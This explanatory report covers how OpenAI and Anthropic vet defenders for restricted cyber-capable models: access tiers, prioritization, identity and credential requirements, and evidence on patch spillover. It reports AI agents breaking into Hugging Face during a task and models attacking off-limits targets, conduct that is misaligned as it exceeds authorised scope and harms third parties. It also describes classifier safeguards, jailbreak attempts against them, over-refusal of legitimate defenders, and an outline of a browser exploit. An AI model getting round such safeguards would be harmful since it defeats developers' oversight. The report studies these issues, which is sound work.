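# Who counts as a defender: eligibility rules for restricted AI cybersecurity models, and whom they exclude

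## What defender access programs offer

Through a defender access program, an AI developer gives approved people or organisations cyber capabilities that it withholds from the public. Two American companies, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), began such programs in early 2026. Their newest models can find and exploit flaws in software, which makes them as valuable for attacking hospitals, banks and power grids as for defending them. The companies therefore block the riskiest uses for ordinary customers and lift some of these blocks for defenders who pass their vetting.

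### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software's owner does not permit. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that uses the flaw, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about, so they have had no days to fix it.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind that the company found with one of its own models. The flaw was in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. When V8 translated JavaScript into faster machine instructions, it sometimes wrongly skipped a safety check while converting values to integers, which turned an undefined value into a very large number. If a page then used that number as a position in a list, V8 could treat the position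 as inside the list and omit the check that would have caught the mistake. An attacker could write a web page that triggered the error, read or overwrote memory belonging to other objects, and perhaps ran the attacker's own code inside the sandbox, which isolates web content from the rest of the computer. Escaping the sandbox would generally require a second vulnerability, which the model also found. OpenAI reported its findings to Google, which fixed the V8 flaw and catalogued it as CVE-2026-15903.

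An attacker would have done the same work, except for telling Google. Defenders need working exploits to prove that a suspected flaw is real, decide what to fix first, and test the patch. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a guide for newly approved companies, suggests building an exploit for a known flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, as a trial task. The trial succeeds if the exploit works on the vulnerable copy and the patched copy rejects the same input, but using that exploit on someone else's server without permission would be a crime.

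Capabilities like these are dual-use, meaning they can help protect systems or attack them, and the wording of a request often doesn't show which the user intends. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, OpenAI holds that risk depends on the user and what the company can learn about them, as well as on the model. This is the argument for vetting users instead of relying only on inspecting their requests.

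### One model in two versions

Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the clearest example of a model released in public and restricted versions. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it said that they were the same underlying model. They differed in their safeguards, the training and automatic filters that make a model refuse or block risky requests. Fable came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch for signs of misuse. When a classifier flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead of Fable. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, although the tests did not include attempts to evade the classifiers. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5 and let only a small group of chosen organisations use it.

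The safety of such a split depends on how well the public version's safeguards hold. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards whatever the request. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced none, though the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards one. Within weeks, a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls that took both models out of service. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported their return on 1 July with a new classifier.

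The arrangement has continued since that episode. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, again describes the two as one model. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is open only to organisations that apply and are approved. Both cost $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $40 per million of output, so the added barrier to using Mythos is approval rather than price.

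Safeguards also block legitimate work. Anthropic reported in June that Fable's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure is an average across all users and a poor guide to how often they trigger for malware analysts, whose work falls in the blocked area. By August, many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

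OpenAI restricts its models with system-level filters, which are like Anthropic's classifiers, and with training that leads the model itself to refuse some requests even when the filters are off. For some approved customers, OpenAI removes only the filters. For others, it supplies a separate model with further training in security work and fewer trained-in refusals. In August, OpenAI tested how often its models would respond to advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, then its general model, completed 1.5% of them with the filters on and 2.0% with them off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specially trained version, completed 95.0%. The test used the kind of request that the general model's training blocks, so the results don't show how much removing the filters helps with routine defensive work such as incident response, where OpenAI expects a benefit.

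These figures measure how readily the models comply with requests. The gap in skill is much smaller, so a vetted customer mostly gets permission to use abilities that the public model already has. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at finding and reporting flaws in a codebase, which OpenAI attributed to the cyber model's shorter reports. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber's successor, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November 2026. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI called it better than the general GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, while Irregular, an outside security lab, found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps.

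Whatever the customer's intentions, a model with fewer safeguards may also attack systems nobody asked it to attack. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI then trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised. It tested the model by giving it a hard assignment surrounded by easily hacked services that were off limits. Without added safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went outside the authorised targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Riley reports that the observed rate with the instructions was zero.

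### The main programs

OpenAI's scheme, the older of the two, began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber, with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership for organisations. In the spring, OpenAI set out to expand it to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. In August, it gave the scheme two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, each with its own entry requirements and permitted work. The tiers are named after Daybreak, the wider defender program that had developed around the scheme.

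Anthropic has run two programs. Project Glasswing began in April 2026 and gave partners that Anthropic chose access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model. The Cyber Verification Program (CVP) takes applications. Until 6 October, it offered approved users a single level of reduced safeguards on Anthropic's less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic then reorganized the CVP into three tiers and added Mythos. Glasswing members kept their existing access and began moving into the highest tier.

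| Program | Begun | Tiers in early December 2026 | Way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of Daybreak (OpenAI) | February 2026; present tiers since 10 August 2026 | Blue; Red, with a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Application. Individuals can apply for Blue only |
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | April 2026 | None of its own; members pass into the CVP's Specialized Access | Selection by Anthropic |
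| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Running by June 2026; present tiers since 6 October 2026 | Defense; Red Team; Specialized Access | Application. Individuals can apply for Defense only |

Google has also given vetted defenders first access to a model at least once, when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026, as Riley noted. Microsoft takes part in Anthropic's programs as a Glasswing launch partner and as one of the cloud companies through which CVP members can use Claude.

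A defender access program works only while the developer, or a cloud company acting for it, runs the model, because filters can stop only the requests that pass through them. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone with enough hardware can run it without the filters, and the developer can no longer control who has access.

### What an approved user can do

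Members of the public can do a lot of security work with these models without special access. Anthropic says in *Cyber Verification Program*, its help page for applicants, that people need no approval to review code, patch known issues or sort through security alerts. Blocks apply once the work involves handling malware or proving that an attack would succeed. OpenAI gives an example of how a model might respond to a user without the right access. Asked for an exploit against a flaw that lets an intruder run code without logging in, the model declines and offers a tool for checking whether a system is exposed.

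The CVP's Defense Access tier covers malware analysis, incident response, writing rules to detect intrusions, and confirming that reported vulnerabilities are real. Red Team Access, for up to 75 users per organisation, adds authorised penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses) and the development of exploits and other offensive tools. Specialized Access, for up to 25 users per organisation, extends that work to systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that carry transfers between banks. Anthropic believes most organisations that run such systems do not need this tier, because their work is defensive and Defense Access covers it. Every tier prohibits certain uses, including denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it fails), mass destruction of data, extortion and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

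OpenAI draws the line between Blue and Red in much the same place, with Blue covering malware analysis and incident response and Red covering exploit development and penetration testing. The programs differ more over which models each tier includes. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, its strongest cyber model, in all three CVP tiers, so an independent researcher approved for Defense Access can use it. At the end of November, OpenAI was reducing refusals for Blue users on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which kept their standard safeguards unless the customer had Red. Blue users who wanted fewer refusals therefore had to use an older model. OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra in broadly the same way as the GPT-6.2 models, but said in November that it was working on extending reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra to Blue.

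Individuals cannot apply for the higher tiers of either program. When OpenAI introduced Red in August, it described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organisations. By late November, it accepted Red applications only from organisations, though some individuals still had access as exceptions.

Both companies warn that approved users will still have some legitimate requests refused. Ordinary membership at both covers only the customer's own security work, and firms that want to serve clients need a separate arrangement. Anthropic adjusts only its cyber safeguards, so a CVP member who asks about dangerous biology faces the same blocks as anyone else.

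### Selection and application

Developers admit people in two ways, and the first is to choose them directly. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Before launching Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic had added about 150 more, in over fifteen countries. Selection lets a developer start quickly with a few organisations it knows. Organisations that aren't chosen can do little about it, because they never applied and so have no refusal to respond to or missing document to supply.

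Anthropic treated selecting participants as a temporary stage. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company said that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release and that in the meantime it planned to add partners and scale up the CVP. When it launched Mythos 5 in June, it also announced a plan to let cybersecurity organisations apply "in a more systematic manner", which it carried out with the October tiers.

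Under open application, the developer publishes its criteria and anyone who meets them may apply. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI committed early to "objective criteria and methods" for deciding who gets advanced capabilities. CVP applicants can look up which documents to prepare and how long a decision should take. The target is two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though Red Team reviews were behind schedule in December. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

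Developers still have considerable discretion under their published criteria. Anthropic warns Red Team applicants that fitting one of its listed descriptions does not guarantee approval. OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which no certificate can prove. At the top of each program, the developer again selects some users itself. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber first to a select group of customers already in Red. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications in depth with the US government, but Glasswing members, which it had picked in the spring, entered this highest tier without that review for the models current in October.

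Six kinds of criteria recur when developers choose partners or judge applications. The criteria on country and government ties come from the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

- Reach is the number of people who depend on the software or service that the applicant protects.
- Sector matters because developers make special provision for critical infrastructure operators, the organisations that run essential services such as power, water, health care or payments.
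- Proof of identity and skill runs from a passport and a selfie for an individual to business registration, professional certificates and past test reports for a penetration-testing firm.
- Security controls, such as login methods that resist phishing, show that a thief could not easily take over the applicant's access.
- Country enters through the laws an organisation works under, the risk that someone diverts the capabilities elsewhere, and the risk that an authority compels the organisation to hand over access.
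- Government ties count against some applicants, since Anthropic takes a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

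## Choosing which organisations to admit first

When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June 2026, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers (the people, often unpaid, who look after open-source software) would likely need the most advanced cyber capabilities. By then it had chosen about 200 organisations. The order of admission mattered because the head start would be short. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and thought they could release them without safeguards against misuse.

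### Ranking defenders by importance and readiness

A policy framework from June 2025, ten months before Glasswing, offers developers a method for choosing which organisations to admit first. Its strategy, called differential access, is to shape who can use powerful cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do.

The method starts with the model. The framework borrows a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute that runs from 0 (no cyber skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The model's highest score in any area counts, so a model with a 2 for one kind of work and a 5 for another ranks as a 5. Broadly, the higher the score, the further the developer should move along a range of three approaches:

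- Promote Access suits low-risk capabilities. The developer opens the model to everyone, or encourages defenders to adopt it through early access and financial incentives.
- Manage Access suits medium-risk capabilities and some higher-risk ones. The developer checks who its users are and gives different groups different permissions.
- Deny by Default is for the most dangerous capabilities, such as a system that would give ordinary criminals the abilities of a state. Only a few chosen defenders get in. The developer may even keep the model to itself and test those defenders' systems for them as a service.

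Some defenders should benefit even under the strictest approach. If none can use the model, everyone will be unprepared for an attacker who builds or steals a similar one. The framework calls this an "offensive overhang".

The developer then sets a goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used open-source code, and gives each defender who could help reach it a score for criticality and a score for maturity. Criticality is how much depends on the organisation, based on its number of users, the essential services that rely on it and its place in other organisations' supply chains. Maturity is how well the organisation protects itself and whether it has the staff and systems to use AI tools. The developer uses the two scores to sort defenders into three priority groups.

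| Group | Criticality | Maturity | Examples | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone defenders | High | High | Makers of operating systems, large cloud and security companies, government cyber agencies | First |
| Low-maturity critical actors | High | Low | Many operators in energy, water and transport | First, with extra support |
| Force multipliers | Lower | High | Independent researchers, universities, people who report flaws for rewards | Second |

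Force multipliers are numerous and scattered, so they are hard to oversee. Under Manage Access, they would probably be among the first to lose access if a model's abilities rose sharply.

Every organisation should also meet baseline conditions before it gets advanced capabilities. It needs at least moderate security and no history of malicious behaviour or major regulatory violations. It also needs a way to monitor its staff's use of the model, experience resolving security incidents, and the capacity to adopt the tools.

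These conditions fit the second group badly. A water company with old control equipment and no AI specialists is among the first priorities, but it lacks the capacity the baseline requires. The framework addresses this by working through the companies that make its equipment, monitor its networks and test its defences. Giving a utility high priority therefore means protecting it early, but not necessarily giving it its own access.

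The framework has no numerical cut-offs for criticality or maturity, and it leaves open which real organisations belong in each tier, as a question for further research. A developer that adopts it still has to decide, for example, whether a hospital software company ranks above a regional power grid.

### Anthropic's two rounds of selection

Anthropic's first round of launch partners included all six of the framework's non-government examples of keystone defenders: Apple, Microsoft, Linux (represented by the Linux Foundation), Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike and Cisco. This overlap doesn't show that Anthropic used the framework, since anyone looking for widely used software would probably choose similar names.

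Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of 7 April, explained the choice of partners by saying that their systems made up "a very large portion of the world's shared cyberattack surface", meaning the places where an attacker could get in. The surface is shared because many organisations run the same operating systems, browsers and cloud services. Including the other organisations given access at launch, the first group came to about 50.

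The second round, on 2 June, added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Most of these organisations also provided critical infrastructure to other countries. Anthropic filled gaps in its coverage of power, water, health care, communications and hardware. Many of the new organisations were vendors, which Anthropic defined as companies or nonprofits that maintain code many other organisations rely on. Every new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving the model.

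Anthropic also gave a clearer rule for this round. It said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In its announcement, Anthropic did not explain how it made the estimates or name the new members. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* identified two from its own sources: Netskope, a cloud security company, and Rubrik, which manages and protects data. Without a full list, outsiders can't check the estimates or tell how many of the new members in power and water ran utilities and how many supplied them.

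The difference matters because a water company that serves one city cannot put 100 million people at risk. Anthropic applied the figure to most partners rather than all, so smaller operators could still have been admitted. But ranking organisations by the number of people affected favours a company that supplies equipment to hundreds of utilities over any one of those utilities.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced new access tiers in October. Glasswing members, selected in the spring, moved into Specialized Access without the review that newcomers face. A newcomer must show that it has authority to test systems such as power grids, and list the work it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic sets no target for how long this review takes.

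Anthropic picked Glasswing members because their code was important, whereas Specialized Access is meant for teams that carry out authorised high-risk attacks on critical systems. An organisation can easily meet the first criterion but not the second, so Anthropic tells newcomers that operating critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify them for the tier. It exempted existing members, which spared them an interruption but gave them a lasting advantage over equally important organisations that it had not picked in the spring. Because the exemption covers only the models current in October, Anthropic can still review these members again for later models.

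### OpenAI's aim of open criteria

A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI set out a different principle in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (14 April 2026). It rejected the idea that a developer should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Instead, it planned to use objective criteria, including strong identity checks, and to automate the decisions over time. It eventually aimed to serve legitimate defenders "large and small".

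*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (May 2026) argues that a fully closed model reduces the risk of misuse, but that its benefits to defenders may be narrow and depend on the developer's private decisions about who gets access. A widely available model helps more defenders but also makes it easier to experiment with attacks. The paper places OpenAI's scheme between the two because OpenAI verifies users but also tries to reach many of them.

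Although OpenAI objected to choosing defenders centrally, its first named participants were much like those Anthropic had openly chosen. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published two days after the statement of principle, listed 17 organisations. Eight were banks or investment firms, and most of the others were security or technology companies. Five (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also Glasswing launch partners. The list covered only part of the program, which OpenAI was expanding to thousands of individuals, and the same announcement named smaller security firms that had received credits to pay for model use.

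OpenAI also considered reach when planning its next steps. In its April action plan, according to TechInformed, it opposed restricting advanced models to a small approved group and proposed expanding access to government users, companies that protect many customers at once and smaller infrastructure providers. It first offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, its most permissive model at the time, to a limited set of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers.

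The main practical difference in April was that defenders could ask to join without OpenAI approaching them first. Objective criteria make this possible, but they don't determine who should be admitted first. A reviewer can use a passport to confirm who an applicant is, but not to learn how many people depend on the applicant's work. If more eligible organisations apply than a developer can review, the developer must either take them in order of arrival or judge their importance, which OpenAI wanted to avoid.

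### How protection reaches people without access

The case for admitting large software suppliers first is that people without access to the model also benefit. A supplier uses the model to find a flaw, writes a patch and sends it to every customer. A clinic that installs the patch gets the same protection against that flaw as a bank does, even if the clinic has never heard of the program.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress update from 22 May, argued that fixing the partners' code reduces risk for the organisations that rely on it and so for billions of end users. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, and anyone who updated Firefox received those fixes. Other benefits reach fewer people. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, which protected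 the bank and its customer but not other banks.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) is the best test so far of whether the wider benefits appeared. It uses public records of software vulnerabilities to compare 13 Glasswing firms, all large and American, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's rules barred from the model. In the six months after the April launch, compared with the six months before, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or 36 extra vulnerabilities per firm each month. The increase was largest among the flaws that could do the most damage, so the firms were not just publishing trivial bugs.

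The estimated effect depends heavily on which firms the Glasswing firms are compared with. Chinese firms are smaller on average and follow different disclosure rules. When Mosk used 26 large firms from outside China instead, the estimated increase was about 40%, and the statistical evidence was weaker. That comparison had to end in May because some of the 26 firms could have joined Glasswing after that, so it missed the months when Glasswing disclosures were highest.

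Mosk then followed the fixes to Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu, which package software from many sources and deliver it to users. Their security teams did not have access to Mythos Preview, but they still passed on fixes for flaws in Glasswing firms' software about as quickly as before, with a median delay of one day. The Glasswing firms also did not become slower at fixing flaws that outsiders reported. This is good evidence for the first part of the spillover argument, since the extra discoveries did not noticeably delay fixes from reaching users.

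Admitting the Glasswing firms also benefited suppliers that were not admitted. Outside researchers who look for flaws in exchange for rewards now had to compete with the Glasswing firms' own teams, so they shifted to other companies' code. Those who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

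The evidence on attacks is harder to interpret, because the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited fell but the number did not change. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, mostly because fewer of the disclosed flaws were already under attack. If a firm discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share halves without users suffering fewer attacks. The result therefore shows that attackers did not turn the extra disclosures into extra attacks, which had been a serious worry, but not that they did less harm. The benefit may come later, if the flaws that firms removed in 2026 are ones that attackers with stronger models would have found in 2027.

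### Where spillover stops

A supplier can fix only its own product, but many attacks succeed because of how a customer has set that product up. The 2025 framework lists five examples of attacks on critical infrastructure and traces each wholly or mainly to misconfiguration. In the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, the intruders did not need a major software flaw because the company's remote-access system lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The system's maker could not have changed that setting by finding and fixing bugs. The five cases show why a utility may need help with its own network, but they are not a representative sample, so we can't use them to estimate how common such attacks are.

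Custom code creates a similar gap. A power company may have its own program for moving data between its control room and its billing system. No outside supplier maintains it and no other organisation uses it, so a flaw will probably remain until someone examines that company's code.

Even after a shared flaw has been patched, customers remain exposed until they install the update. Mosk could see when suppliers and Linux distributions released fixes but not when users applied them. Anthropic acknowledged that this delay is often long and advised organisations to shorten it. Some infrastructure operators cannot easily do so, because their control equipment is decades old or kept on isolated networks. Disclosing a flaw can leave these operators worse off for a time, since Mosk cites earlier research in which attacks on a vulnerability rose by several orders of magnitude after its disclosure.

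Some discoveries never reach the patching stage. Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first month, while Mosk's main estimate implies only about 470 extra public disclosures a month across the 13 firms. The two figures cover different groups, and companies often wait for a fix before publishing, but the gap suggests many discoveries were still in a queue. Fixes were even scarcer in open-source software, where volunteers often do the patching. Five months into Glasswing, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings, or 0.8% of the total.

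### Weighing reach against places

A simple calculation shows how these considerations affect the order of admission. For each organisation, a developer could estimate:

people protected per year = people who depend on it × yearly chance of a severe attack × share of such attacks that access would prevent

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer can admit either one software vendor with 100 million users or 200 utilities with 50,000 customers each. The vendor has a 2% chance of suffering a severe attack in a given year, and access would prevent 5% of such attacks. The utilities are easier targets with more basic problems, so each faces a 10% chance, and access would prevent 30%.

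| | One vendor | 200 utilities |
|---|---|---|
| People who depend on them | 100 million | 10 million |
| Yearly chance of a severe attack | 2% | 10% |
| Share that access would prevent | 5% | 30% |
| People protected per year | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| People protected per admission | 100,000 | 1,500 |

Admitting all the utilities brings three times the benefit of admitting the vendor, even though they serve a tenth as many people. But admitting the vendor does as much good as admitting about 67 utilities. If the developer has only one place, it should choose the vendor. If it can review at least 67 utilities with the effort that one vendor takes, it does at least as well by admitting them.

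Anthropic's 100-million-person estimate corresponds to the first line of the table. It leaves out how likely an attack is and how much the model would help, and the utilities in this example score higher on both. It also leaves out what the organisation could do without access. A large vendor with its own security researchers and a good public model might find many of the same flaws anyway, in which case the developer should count only the additional attacks that access prevents.

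The result depends especially on the vendor's figures. If only half of its users install the patches, the number protected falls to 50,000, which 34 utilities can match. If a typical attack reaches a tenth of the vendor's users rather than all of them, the number falls to 10,000, which seven utilities can match. Conversely, one vendor might supply the control software for all 200 utilities, and admitting it would then protect many of their customers too. The formula also gives a day without water the same weight as a stolen email password, which favours the vendor if its product is less essential.

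With these reservations, the calculation supports different rules for different kinds of review. Large vendors should usually come first when staff must examine each case at length, because places are then scarce. Glasswing worked this way in April 2026, and the CVP's Specialized Access still does. When checks are quick and largely automatic, admitting another small applicant takes little work, and the developer gains more from admitting a wide range of organisations. Defense Access, with its two-day target for decisions, is closer to this case, and in early December Anthropic set no default limit on users per organisation. A small utility that is admitted may still need a subsidy or outside staff before it can use the model.

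## Proving identity and professional standing

Defense Access, the CVP's lowest tier, requires little proof, which makes quick decisions possible. As of 2 December 2026, Anthropic asked applicants for this tier to verify their identity, describe their security work and accept the program's terms. Organisations also had to confirm that they had some basic security controls. Applicants did not need a certificate, a publication or a client, because Anthropic required professional evidence only for the next tier, Red Team Access, where users can develop exploits and offensive tools.

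### Identity checks for Defense Access

An individual needs a paid Claude plan, a physical government photo ID, and a phone with a camera in case Anthropic asks for a live selfie. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries, but not photocopies, scans, digital driving licences, temporary paper IDs or employee badges.

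Persona, an outside identity-verification company, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can look at the records Persona holds, for example when someone appeals. OpenAI also uses Persona, so a person whose documents Persona cannot verify may have trouble joining either company's program.

An organisation supplies its legal name, address and business registration number, and the person applying on its behalf shows a photo ID. That person must be an owner or administrator of the organisation's Claude account. If the organisation has its own domain, the account should use an email address at that domain.

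These checks tie the account to a real person or a registered business. Someone Anthropic has removed for misuse can't easily return under a new email address, and investigators have a name to start from. But a passport doesn't show that its holder works in security, and the main evidence for that at this tier is the applicant's own description of the work, which a careful liar could invent. Anthropic accepts this risk for the tier's narrower set of permissions, and normally requires members to let it retain their data so it can watch for misuse.

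### Evidence for Red Team Access

Red Team Access is open only to organisations with an account on Claude Enterprise or Claude Console, Anthropic's service for developers. In October, Anthropic's help page listed general requirements: details of the organisation and the applicant, a description of the work and a statement about security controls. By 2 December, Anthropic had published separate lists of evidence for four kinds of applicant.

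| Applicant | Evidence |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of the organisation's security program; the team's name, lead and approximate headcount; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; one proof of the team's skill |
| Established testing firm | One of these in the firm's own name: a CVE Numbering Authority listing, full membership of FIRST, a recent CVE credit, or an accreditation such as CREST, CHECK or FedRAMP 3PAO |
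| Smaller testing firm with none of those | A business registration that dates back a year or more; a public description of the testing it sells; two or more testers who hold certificates in offensive security; one redacted document from the past year, which can be a test report, a statement of work or a client's reference |
| Government red team | The same as an in-house team, without the proof of a security program |

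An in-house team can prove its organisation's security program by submitting the cybersecurity section of the latest annual report, a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type II report. It can also cite a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, if the program has run for at least 12 months. Critical infrastructure operators may instead cite a security obligation that applies to their sector, but they must also supply their listing in a sector registry.

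In-house and government teams can prove their skill by naming members who hold offensive security certifications, showing public work such as research or conference talks, or submitting a redacted report of an internal test. A company that relies on outside testers cannot apply on their behalf, because Anthropic wants the testing firm itself to apply.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as through a public registry or the issuer of a certificate. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence must match the applicant's, which could be awkward for researchers who publish under a pseudonym.

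### What the credentials cost

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To get a certificate, an organisation must show an outside auditor how it identifies risks, who is responsible for them and how it checks that its controls work. The auditor then returns for yearly checks. A SOC 2 Type II report gives an accounting firm's opinion on whether a company's controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Auditors quote for each job and generally charge larger organisations more. Many software companies already have one of these documents because their business customers ask for it.

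OSCP (Offensive Security Certified Professional) is a certificate for individual testers. Candidates have about a day to break into a set of practice machines, and then write a report on how they did it. OffSec, the training company that runs the exam, sells the course with one exam attempt from $1,749 and the exam alone for $1,699, so an experienced tester who skips the course saves only $50. The course has 304 hours of content, nearly eight weeks of full-time study. Holders must renew the newer OSCP+ version every three years. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the course as intermediate in its training catalogue. GPEN and CREST Registered Tester, which Anthropic also names, are similar certificates from other bodies.

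The CVE list is a public catalogue in which each known vulnerability has its own number. An entry can credit the person or organisation that found the flaw. A credit is free, but getting one means finding a new flaw, reporting it and waiting for the entry to appear. Anthropic asks for a "recent" credit without giving a cut-off date.

A CVE Numbering Authority can assign CVE numbers itself, usually for flaws in its own products or its own research. It pays no fee and signs no contract, according to *CNAs and CVE Counting*, a guide from NIST, the US standards agency. Most authorities are software vendors or other organisations with a record of researching vulnerabilities. Candidates do training exercises in judging which reports belong on the CVE list. They also need a public policy for handling vulnerability reports and a public place to announce flaws, according to the CVE Program's *Become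 a CNA to Assign Your Own CVE IDs* (2019). Under the program's *CNA Rules v4.1.0*, the CVE Board can revoke the status for serious or repeated breaches.

FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, is an international association of teams that handle security incidents. FIRST (2023) estimates that its membership process takes about seven months. A team must find two existing members to sponsor it, and the main sponsor should come from outside the team's parent organisation. The team assesses its own maturity against a standard checklist, then the main sponsor visits its premises or inspects them by video. Both sponsors write letters of support, other members can object, and the FIRST board votes.

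An undated FIRST flyer lists an $800 application fee, a $2,000 annual fee and a minimum of two people for a full member team. The fees may have changed since. In January 2026, SecurityBrief US's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026) put the membership at just over 820 teams worldwide, so few organisations can use this route.

The remaining accreditations belong to companies that test or assess other people's systems. CREST is a nonprofit that vets testing companies and separately examines individual testers. CHECK is a British government scheme for companies that test public-sector and critical systems. A FedRAMP 3PAO is an assessor accredited to examine cloud services for the US federal government. All three involve outside scrutiny of the company, but CHECK and FedRAMP accreditation are worth getting mainly for firms that want British or US government work.

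| Credential | Direct fee | Main demand on time |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Auditor's quote | Preparation, audit and yearly checks |
| SOC 2 Type II | Auditor's quote | Controls must run for the period under review, usually 3 to 12 months |
| OSCP | From $1,749 with the course; $1,699 without | Up to 304 hours of course content, plus the exam |
| CVE credit | None | Finding and reporting a new flaw |
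| CVE Numbering Authority | None | Training exercises, then continuing work on reports |
| Full FIRST membership | $2,000 a year plus $800 to apply, on the undated flyer | About seven months |

### OpenAI's checks

OpenAI has separate routes for individuals, companies and governments. Before starting the identity check, an individual must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and protect the account with a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check, further identity checks of the kind banks use, and other signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. Passing all of these does not guarantee approval. A successful applicant gets Daybreak Blue.

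In April, companies had to ask an OpenAI representative for access, Help Net Security reported. By the end of November, they could apply from inside OpenAI's products, although an administrator had to approve and submit the form. One approval covers both ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer service.

According to OpenAI's November onboarding guide, Persona next emails the company's contact to carry out a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate version of an ID check. OpenAI then checks the company's eligibility and suitability itself, and decides whether it may have Blue, Red or both. Red requires separate approval and what OpenAI calls "stronger verification". A large contract does not guarantee either tier.

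OpenAI publishes the account requirements for individuals, the steps companies go through and some general factors it considers, including the intended use and the applicant's cybersecurity capabilities. The first question on *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form for companies, is whether the applicant is a government body or working for one. OpenAI's guidance doesn't list the certificates, company age or past work that would qualify a testing firm for Red, or explain what the suitability checks involve. When an individual fails verification, OpenAI's support staff cannot give details of the checks behind the result.

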